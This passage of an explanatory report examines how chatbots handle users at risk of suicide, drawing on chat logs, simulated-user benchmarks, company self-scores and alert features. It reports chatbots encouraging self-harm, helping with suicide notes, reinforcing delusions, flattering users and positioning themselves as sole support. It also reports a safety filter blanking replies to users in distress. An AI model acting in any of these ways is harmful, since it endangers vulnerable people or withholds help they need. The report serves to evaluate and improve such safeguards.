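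Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven of the 69. These categories can overlap, since a chatbot might express sympathy and give a hotline number, then write something dangerous two messages later. The cases without discouragement or a referral were not necessarily harmful, since some replies may have been sympathetic but incomplete.

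The 9.9% figure is alarming but imprecise. If the 69 messages were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 5% to 19%. But one user in a long crisis can contribute many of them, so the real range is probably wider. The labels for the chatbot's replies are less certain than the count of 69, because the researchers checked only a sample of those labels by hand. In a sample covering all 28 categories, the AI model's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

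The chatbots are also old. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, and another 11.8% were with its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and has since replaced both. The researchers could not identify the model for nine participants and did not have enough data to say whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. The 9.9% describes replies to a small group of badly affected users, mostly from a model that is now more than two years old, so it is not an estimate of how often current chatbots fail.

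The logs are more useful for showing how a conversation can become dangerous over time. All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a friendly bond with it. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Such messages may prolong the conversation, or people who are already deeply attached may both write them and stay longer. Either way, these users spent a lot of time in long conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards are less reliable, and a test with a single message would not reveal that weakness.

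Moore and colleagues could not follow users all the way from disclosure to help. A log shows whether a chatbot recommended calling someone, but not whether the user called or what that person did next, unless the user came back and wrote about it. Logs also leave out events outside the chat, such as a friend dropping by or a parent noticing that something was wrong.

### Evidence of rescues

Some people, including the 30 Replika users whom Omary and Huddleston cite, say that a chatbot kept them alive. These users are the best witnesses to what they felt. But while readers can follow parts of Rottenberg's and Raine's conversations step by step, the Replika survey does not show how close the danger was, what the chatbot wrote, or whether a friend or clinician was helping at the same time.

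To document a rescue well, researchers would need the messages from before and after the crisis, some evidence of what the person intended to do, and an account from anyone who stepped in. They would also need to check on the person days or weeks later, because suicidal thoughts can return. The log might show that the chatbot talked the user through a dangerous hour without anybody else knowing, or that it persuaded the user to wake a parent, in which case the chatbot and the parent both deserve credit.

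No alert could have led to a rescue in the Rottenberg and Raine cases, because OpenAI introduced its alerts only after both deaths. OpenAI has the best evidence of what the alerts have achieved since then, but it did not tell NPR how many people had signed up for Trusted Contact or how often the feature was used. A reliable account of a rescue by alert would have to come from the user or the contact, because OpenAI knows that it sent a message but not what happened when the contact checked on the user.

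Families also do things that may prevent a death without anyone realizing it. Rottenberg's parents took her in, supported her and helped her get care. Those steps did not save her life in the end, but they may have got her through earlier dangerous nights, though nobody can tell from the log whether they did. If she had survived the winter, there would probably have been no news story, and the chatbot and her parents might each have received too much credit or none.

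### What case records leave out

Case records cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a suicide. Some plaintiffs in the 33 coordinated lawsuits allege harms other than death, so the number of lawsuits is not a count of deaths. Dividing that number by OpenAI's estimate of users at risk would not give a meaningful rate either, because the estimate covers one week and the lawsuits describe events over many months.

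Some people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot shortly before, even if it had no effect on them. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, that would be 90,000 deaths a year among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, even if the chatbot contributed to none of them. A recent conversation is therefore weak evidence of cause. A conversation in which the chatbot gave dangerous information or discouraged the user from seeking help is stronger evidence, but it does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. The user might have found the same information elsewhere, told a friend, or told nobody.

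The public record omits both helpful and harmful conversations. Cases that end badly attract lawyers and reporters, while someone who calls a crisis line and recovers has little reason to publish the chat that led to the call. But harmful conversations can also stay hidden. Rottenberg's family learned of hers only because a friend asked to see her laptop, and Matthew Raine found his son's because he was looking for an explanation on his son's phone. Other families may never look, or may keep what they find private. Nobody can tell from the public cases whether the missing conversations are mostly harmful or mostly helpful.

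Even so, a single well-documented case can disprove a sweeping claim. Rottenberg's log shows that a chatbot can recommend 988 and a therapist while the people closest to the user remain unaware of the danger, and that having a therapist and attentive parents does not guarantee that any of them will find out. Designers can use the case to identify what a safeguard has to handle, though not to estimate how common either failure is.

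Companies could fill some of these gaps. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases would let researchers compare people who came to harm with people who wrote similar things and did not. To learn about rescues, researchers would also need to follow up with consenting users and ask whether they contacted anyone and how they are now.

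## Tests of chatbots with simulated users

A simulated user is a script or an AI model that plays someone in distress. Researchers can send the same persona to dozens of chatbots, repeat each conversation many times and change a single detail, without exposing a real person in crisis to harmful replies. They can also test how a newer model replies to the same persona, which a chat log can't show because it records a single conversation.

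In an early test in 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental-health care. They rated 15 of the chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for a different country. Tests from 2026 cover newer models and usually continue the conversation well beyond the first reply.

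### How a simulated test works

Staff at Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the test's scores against clinicians' judgment.

In the test, an AI model plays a persona and writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. Clinicians wrote ten personas, all adults, who differ in background, symptoms, level of suicide risk (from none to immediate) and how openly they talk about that risk. For the validation study, three models each played the ten personas with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which made 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

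The scoring guide covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. Each point is rated "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", with a separate option if no risk came up. The rating depends on the worst thing the chatbot does, regardless of how many good replies it gives.

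Clinicians could not read tens of thousands of conversations, so an AI model, known as the judge, applies the guide. To find out whether it can be trusted, six Spring Health clinicians rated the 90 conversations, three to each conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

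An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two clinicians who rated the same point disagreed about 17% of the time. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time. Allowing for rounding, that gives the reported alpha of 0.77. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 for GPT-4o and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the four models used as judges. These scores do not show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a majority view smooths out individual quirks.

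The judges were less reliable at catching serious failures. When the clinicians' consensus rating was "high potential for harm", the four judges matched it in 77% to 85% of cases, so an automated score may miss about one serious failure in five. The clinicians also disagreed with one another, most often between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". They disagreed about a third of the time on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, the point that matters most to critics of guardrails.

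Even so, in half of the three chatbots' conversations, the GPT-4o judge marked the chatbot as potentially harmful because it never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger, which a crisis counselor asks early and directly.

The simulated users were only partly convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave the users' overall presentation a median of 4 and their communication style a median of 3, and complained that the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' impression of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time. Risk is hardest for a chatbot to recognize in guarded users, so if a model playing one discloses too freely, the test is easier than intended.

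All the researchers and raters worked for Spring Health, and clinicians who share an employer may agree with each other more than other clinicians would. The team has published its code, conversations and ratings, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

### Obvious crises and gray areas

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much larger test. It used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. AI judges scored 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. Half of these behaviors have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

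To help Transluce make its simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats over a set period and sent it anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). This gave Transluce better material than most testers have, although it had to rely on the companies' own scans. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with the companies, along with the transcripts and scores.

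The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped a user carry it out, and they did more than older ones to connect users with other people. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce tested both generations with the same simulated users, so the results are good evidence that the models themselves have improved. They are weaker evidence of what people experienced with the older models, because Transluce could test those only through their APIs (interfaces for outside software), and the consumer apps of 2024 and 2025 may have had additional safeguards.

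Most of the remaining problems arose when a chatbot treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models were often willing to help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user, and some helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios. ChatGPT had failed in a similar way when it helped Sophie Rottenberg improve her suicide note. Transluce calls creative writing a gray area because a chatbot that refused all fiction about suicide would turn away novelists and people who write to cope.

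Helpful and harmful behavior now often appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful text that should have raised concern. This is progress, because older models were more likely to produce such text without expressing any concern. But a test that checks only for a hotline number would pass some dangerous replies.

With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce then compared the companies' consumer apps with their APIs. Apart from the banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Most other researchers test through APIs because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but their tests could miss protections built into the apps. Transluce's comparison reduces that concern for the chatbots' replies, but it does not show what banners, alerts or human reviewers add.

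### When the user turns down help

A user who receives a referral may decline it. Many people do not follow up on crisis referrals, and people with worse symptoms are often more reluctant to accept help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to a refusal in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*.

In September 2026 they ran conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The user's side followed a fixed script that opened with one of 15 statements clinicians had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active suicidal thoughts, and five an intent to act. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined it. If the next reply still recommended help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines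 about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied. They ran each opening ten times with each chatbot, for 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in all.

The researchers used a broad definition of a referral. A reply counted if it advised the user to get in touch with anyone outside the chat, whether a friend or a crisis service, or just to stay close to somebody. By this definition, 99.7% of first replies contained a referral, and the other eight conversations got one later. Almost every first referral named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. About 73% of these replies also asked whether the user was safe.

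The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help once the simulated user had refused it. Nepal and colleagues defined persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, which renewed its referral only once or twice across all 150 conversations, to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which almost always continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

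A chatbot may stop recommending outside help but still ask about the user's safety. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for the United States and Britain, which the user declined. The chatbot replied that it was "not going anywhere" and asked about the user's safety, but did not mention outside help again. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted longest in recommending help, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help, with an average persistence of 8.17, and also asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

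The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation between how long a chatbot kept recommending help and how likely it was to present itself this way was −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Gatekeeper training, by contrast, teaches people to connect someone with help rather than become their main support. If such replies lead real users to rely on the chatbot, other people might be less likely to learn of the crisis. The conversations were scripted, so they cannot show whether real users would respond this way.

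The severity of the user's disclosure affected how chatbots responded, but much less than which chatbot the user was talking to. On average, chatbots sustained 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intent to act than after a passive wish to be dead. About 54% of all conversations included a new referral after the user moved on to medieval history, and the odds were about ten times as high after a statement of intent as after a passive wish.

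Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five cases. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and slightly in the Gemini Flash line, which started near the maximum. It stayed close to zero in both Claude lines. These results are compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models do more to connect users with people, because a model can offer help more readily at first and drop the subject sooner after a refusal. The data do not show why persistence fell, but companies may have tried to stop their chatbots from reciting hotline numbers where they are unwelcome.

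The most useful result may be that of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Someone may have had a bad experience with a crisis line or, like Rottenberg, be hiding the worst from a therapist they already have. The VERA-MH scoring guide treats addressing such barriers as good practice. The 2.0% excludes any replies that asked about barriers without also urging help, but most of the chatbots that kept recommending help were evidently repeating themselves.

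Nepal and colleagues do not treat a high persistence score as a good result in itself. They consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they also think repetition alone is not enough, and they write that the right amount of persistence remains unclear. A user may close the app after seeing the same phone number for the tenth time, but if the chatbot respects a refusal, the user may either keep talking and accept help later or never hear of it again. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help.

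The low scores are especially hard to interpret because the refusal phase ended with the first reply that contained no referral. A chatbot that spent one reply listening and would have repeated the referral in the next therefore scored the same as one that had stopped making referrals altogether. The change of subject gave the chatbot another chance to make a referral, but in an artificial setting. The simulated user also had no age, history or reasons for refusing, and the researchers used APIs without the instructions and banners that an app may add.

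The referral counts look reliable. During the conversations, one AI model classified whether each reply contained a referral, and a second model's later classifications matched in 98.6% of cases. Finer classifications, such as whether a chatbot presented itself as a source of support, depend on the second model. One team member checked 100 replies and agreed with about 91% of that model's classifications.

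### Why DistressBench gives a different picture

Five days before the date on Nepal and colleagues' paper, TIME published an article that seemed to report the opposite finding. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots spotted distress well but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The research it covered was *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI. The figure behind the report, 35.3%, is not the share of conversations with no referral, though it is easy to read it that way.

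DistressBench consists of 718 conversations whose user messages come from clinicians and crisis counselors. In 299 of them the user writes one message, and in nearly all the rest the user writes three. The user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. Each conversation has its own checklist, averaging about ten items. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the items, added many more, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A chatbot's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items.

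Rein and colleagues calculated the 35.3% from the conversations in which a model met every item on recognizing the crisis. It is the share of those conversations in which the model missed at least one item on resources, such as a particular service or safety step. A reply that named a crisis line could still count as a miss if it left out something else the clinicians had asked for.

The researchers examined a random sample of 200 of these misses. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had offered some route to human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. The figure is also high because DistressBench scores only the final reply, so a chatbot that gave a hotline number in its first reply but not in its last could lose credit. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the last reply left out a route to help that the chatbot had offered earlier.

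| | Nepal and colleagues | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | Direct statements of suicidal thoughts, then refusals | Varied messages about suicide, self-harm and related crises, some of them indirect |
| What the chatbot must do | Recommend any person or service outside the chat, or being near someone | Take every resource step on the clinicians' checklist |
| Replies behind the main figure | First reply | Final reply |
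| Main figure | Referral in 99.7% of first replies | A step missing in 35.3% of recognized crises |

The two results are close when measured the same way. If 5.5% of the 35.3% had no route to human help, then about 98% of the recognized crises had at least one. This estimate is rough because it relies on 200 conversations. It also leaves out conversations in which a model did not fully recognize the crisis, where a missing referral is probably more common. The median model met 82.5% of the recognition items, but the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met only 20.2%. Nepal and colleagues' users were much harder to misunderstand because they said outright that they were suicidal.

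DistressBench shows more about what a chatbot does besides giving a phone number. The median model met 94.5% of the checklist items on avoiding harmful content and 70.3% of those on resources, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. Models did hardly any better when the user was closer to acting. Overall, the median model scored 71.4% and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the checklists in front of them, so this is not a fair measure of how a human helper would perform. Other studies test that directly.

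Longer replies also tend to score higher. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh. Some of the extra length may be useful, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

The checklists also revealed a failure that an older style of test, which rewards refusal, would have marked as safe. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a safety filter had blocked the reply. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

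### Teenagers

Age limits and parental controls depend partly on the idea that a chatbot will behave better if it knows the user is young. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFE-Teen* with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions and used to run 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot received a system prompt with the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

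The failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it, and every chatbot improved. The researchers scored 22 criteria, from recognizing an eating disorder to refusing romantic roleplay, and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. This makes the rates higher than a simple average over conversations would be, so the 24.9% figure does not mean that a quarter of conversations went badly.

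The prompt worked best on behavior it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But with or without the prompt, chatbots failed to respond 52% of the time when a teenager only hinted at suicide, and failed to respond properly in about three-quarters of cases when self-harm came up. An instruction to get help for a teenager in danger is of little use if the chatbot doesn't recognize the danger. Better age detection could therefore reduce some harms but do little about the most serious one.

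Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that nine of the chatbots produced before replying. When the text missed the risk entirely, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for all the steps that the situation required, 58% failed. When it included both, 14% failed. In a small share of cases, the text identified the danger but included a decision to skip or delay a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. This suggests one explanation for the low persistence that Nepal and colleagues measured, at least in some models, although saved reasoning may not fully show how a chatbot arrives at its reply.

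To isolate the effect of such a refusal, the team copied the conversation whenever a chatbot suggested outside help and continued it twice, once with the teenager agreeing and once with the teenager declining. Declining raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. Companies can apparently do a good deal through instructions alone to stop a chatbot from replacing the people a user has turned away.

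The AI judge's decisions are less certain than the size of the test suggests. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 decisions could be compared on whether a reply had passed, and the alpha for these was 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues consider reliable.

### Companion chatbots

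Most of these tests use general-purpose models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared such models with companion products. The researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI safety organization FAR.AI. They used the public interfaces, so the results reflect each product's own character and instructions.

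Six simulated users, from a teenage boy to an elderly person, held 20-turn conversations with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. The user had thoughts of suicide in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. An AI judge marked each harmful behavior with a red flag, such as playing down the danger or encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot instead of professional care.

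The companion products averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, and the general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0. The general-purpose chatbots varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as many as the least harmful companion, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. The companion products did badly at both stages of the crisis. When the user had a plan, they more often glorified suicide, encouraged steps toward it or gave dangerous information. Good results for ChatGPT or Claude therefore don't show that a companion app is safe, and Grok's result shows that a general-purpose chatbot isn't necessarily safe either.

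Liao and colleagues checked their judge less thoroughly than the VERA-MH team did. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors, but not the judge's verdicts on the conversations. The judge, GPT-5.4, and the model it scored were both made by OpenAI. Bentley and colleagues advise against this because a model may score others from its own family too highly. Such a bias probably can't explain the gap between 2.1 and 15.1, but it could have skewed the exact counts. The personas were Singaporean, and some used local slang that a chatbot trained mainly on American or European text may misread.

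### What simulated users cannot show

Researchers often accept a simulated test if its results are similar to those from real dialogues, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that they seldom check whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones. The crisis tests have had some of these checks, but only limited ones. Clinicians gave the simulated users in VERA-MH mixed ratings for realism. They found the SAFE-Teen simulator mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers reviewed its messages.

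The conversations are also short compared with those in the case records. Most end within 20 exchanges, whereas Adam Raine spent hours a day with ChatGPT, according to his parents' complaint. Rein and colleagues included a small set of longer conversations, in which trained testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to make one model fail. The model committed at least one violation in 18 of the 20 conversations, most often by flattering the user or going along with them. This shows that a model that does well on short tests can fail in a long conversation, but not how often this happens to people who are not trying to cause it.

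Another reason not to apply failure rates from simulations to all users is that testers deliberately choose difficult cases, and most of their simulated users are at risk, while most real users are not. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore give a meaningless total. Because most simulated users are at risk, the tests also provide little information about false alarms. In 1,000 conversations with users who are not at risk, a detector with 99% specificity would raise about ten false alarms, and one with 99.9% would raise about one. Researchers would need thousands of ordinary conversations to tell the two detectors apart reliably.

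Some tests now cover more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. Mock and colleagues count 1,215 test items in the benchmark and note that it does not score full conversations.

A simulated crisis can sometimes test a service's human response as well as the chatbot's reply. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* tested apps for teenagers by simulating psychiatric crises. With two school-based apps, Alongside and Sonar, someone was speaking by phone to the guardian listed on the account no more than 15 minutes after the simulated teenager first disclosed a crisis. This is direct evidence that those services can bring in a human quickly. Because the teenager was imaginary, the test could not show how a frightened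 parent would handle the call or whether a real teenager would be safer that night.

Simulated users cannot be saved or harmed, so these tests do not measure how a chatbot's replies affect real people. A script that declines help ten times cannot be used to tell whether a real person would have agreed after the third suggestion or closed the app after the second. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether VERA-MH scores predict what happens to users, and Rein and colleagues do not claim that theirs do. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are at opposite ends of the persistence scale, but there is no evidence yet about which of them leaves more people alive and in touch with someone who can help. Finding out would require following real users after each kind of reply.

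## What deployed safeguards, alerts to humans and laws have done

Chatbot companies can follow real users after a reply more easily than outside researchers can, because they store the conversations and can record whether a user taps a hotline link or comes back the next day. But the figures OpenAI has published mostly describe its chatbot's replies, and Zuromski and colleagues found that companies do not share their click data.

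### OpenAI's scores for its own replies

In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had changed the model's replies about suicide and self-harm. The company judged the replies against its own guides to good and bad behavior, which outside mental-health experts had reviewed. Any reply that did not fully follow the guides counted as a failure, so the failures presumably range from clumsy referrals to dangerous replies.

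The size of the improvement depends on the measure. OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, a document on its safety tests, gives a second set of scores. The reductions in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the scores, and OpenAI published the other two.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Replies that met the standard | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---:|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored by software | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 77% before, 91% after | 61% |
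| Separate test on intent to self-harm | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 87.4% before, 93.3% after | 47% |
| 630 replies to difficult conversations, rated by experts | GPT-4o | Only the reduction given | 52% |
| Replies to real users | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Only the reduction given | 65% (estimate) |

OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 91% score therefore does not mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply. The estimated 65% reduction does come from real use, but it is hard to interpret without a starting rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 10% of the replies to those 500 messages had fallen short before the update, failures would have dropped from 50 to about 18. If only 1% had fallen short,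 failures would have dropped from 5 to about 2.

The experts who rated replies for OpenAI also disagreed fairly often about what a good reply is, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time across suicide, other mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot. A 91% score from software shows that the replies fit OpenAI's guides, but a clinician might still object to some of them. Transluce also found that newer models did better when it tested them with simulated users, so it is more certain that replies improved than how much they improved.

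Long conversations are a harder test, and OpenAI's figures on them are difficult to reconcile. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it announced that new training had improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the rates before and after. If the 50% means 50% more safe replies, the earlier rate was at most 67%, because the increase would have taken a higher rate past 100%. The May test must then have been much harder than the October one. If the 50% means that half of the failures disappeared, the earlier rate could have been almost anything.

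The May update also dealt with danger that emerges over several chats. Safe replies in such cases involving suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI rated the "safety summaries" that carry information between chats 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them in a later chat. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries did little damage to everyday conversations, but it doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

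OpenAI wrote both the standard and the tests, so its scores cannot be compared with any that Anthropic, Google, Meta or Character.AI might produce using their own standards. McBain, the RAND researcher who called for independent benchmarks, told 404 Media that they should cover risk levels from low to very high and that companies should publish their results. McBain also wants monitoring after release. Shared tests would make the companies' replies comparable, and monitoring could show whether chatbots do as well with real users as they do in the tests.

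### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone an adult user has named, but only if that person has accepted the invitation. If the first person declines, the user can ask another adult.

If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers look at the case only after that. This order gives users a chance to explain things in their own words, but it also means that reviewers can't stop the warning from appearing in a false alarm. For example, a novelist whose chapter triggers the software will see the warning even if a reviewer clears the case minutes later.

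If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification encouraging them to check in. It does not include a transcript of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour, but this is a goal rather than a measured result, and it does not include the time before the contact reads the message.

Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves. This keeps the arrangement voluntary, but someone becoming more suicidal could switch off the alert when it is most needed. A user who regrets a message after seeing the warning might also try to remove the contact before the review ends. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether that would stop the alert.

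The feature is also easy to miss. In September 2026, an NPR reporter who used ChatGPT had never seen a notice about it, and neither had the reporter's editor or several other users. A producer then set up a new account, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

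Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before they are in an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow.

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. So they may be the least willing to name someone, and Lockman doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome this in the way a trained clinician could. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

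An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Even a large number of sign-ups could leave most people in crisis without a contact. If 5% of adult users had a contact, and people at risk signed up at the same rate, ChatGPT would have nobody to alert for 19 of every 20 people in crisis. If people at risk signed up less often, as Lockman's observation suggests they might, the feature would reach even fewer of them.

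To judge the feature, outsiders would need to know how many users have signed up, how many cases the software flags, how many the reviewers clear, and what the contacts find when they check in. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already gives totals on another sensitive subject, listing 126,597 reports of child exploitation to a US clearinghouse between January and June 2026. OpenAI could also publish totals for self-harm alerts without identifying anyone.

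### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature grew out of its alerts to parents. An adult chooses who will be told about a crisis, but a teenager usually can't, because the alerts go to their parents. A parent can do more than most other contacts, such as stay with the child overnight or arrange care the next day, but this helps only if the parent responds well.

Omary and Huddleston, who oppose strict age limits, say some adolescents live in households where it is not safe to disclose a need for therapy. An alert to a parent could lead to an argument or punishment for these teenagers. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring whether teenagers could name another trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. This would help a teenager who finds it easier to talk to an aunt or a coach. It might do little for someone afraid of a parent, because that parent could object to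 the choice.

Alerts also have to arrive in time. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases within an hour, but with the two school-based apps that Common Sense Media tested, a person was on the phone with the guardian within 15 minutes. A phone call also lets the helper explain what happened and check that the guardian has understood. Calls cost more than automatic messages, and a service with a few thousand students can probably manage them more easily than one with hundreds of millions of users.

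Teenagers who know about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot or write about suicide less directly. Keeping the alerts secret would avoid some of that at first, but a teenager who found out might never trust the service again. OpenAI could measure the effect on disclosure by inviting some families, chosen at random, to link their accounts earlier than others, then comparing how often teenagers in the two groups mention suicidal thoughts. It would also have to ask the teenagers how they were doing, because they could mention suicidal thoughts less often whether they were hiding them or feeling less distressed.

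### When companies contact the police

Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI refers imminent threats against others to the police, but not self-harm cases. This protects people who would stop talking if they feared a police visit. But when someone in immediate danger has no linked parent or trusted contact, the company may know of the danger without telling anyone who could go to them.

Lawsuits have challenged this restraint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), a California legislative analysis, cites one involving a 26-year-old Florida man who died by suicide. According to the suit, he had told ChatGPT the concrete steps he was taking toward suicide, and nobody alerted the authorities. It is uncertain whether a police visit would have saved him, or whether he would have written so openly if he had expected one.

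Another weakness is that banning a user can leave a company unaware of a danger that remains. The same analysis describes a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its software flagged posts about violence, but had not told the Canadian police. After the shooting, the company discovered that the attacker had opened another account. A company that suspended a suicidal user could lose track of the danger in the same way.

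The case also shows that harm to self and harm to others can overlap, although most people with suicidal thoughts are not a threat to anyone else. A company that contacts the police about one but not the other needs reviewers who can tell them apart from text alone. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering gentler ways to connect people with help, including one-click access to emergency services and a network of licensed professionals whom users could contact through ChatGPT. Users would still have to make contact themselves, but a professional in the network could respond without an employee having to decide whether to send the police.

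### What California requires

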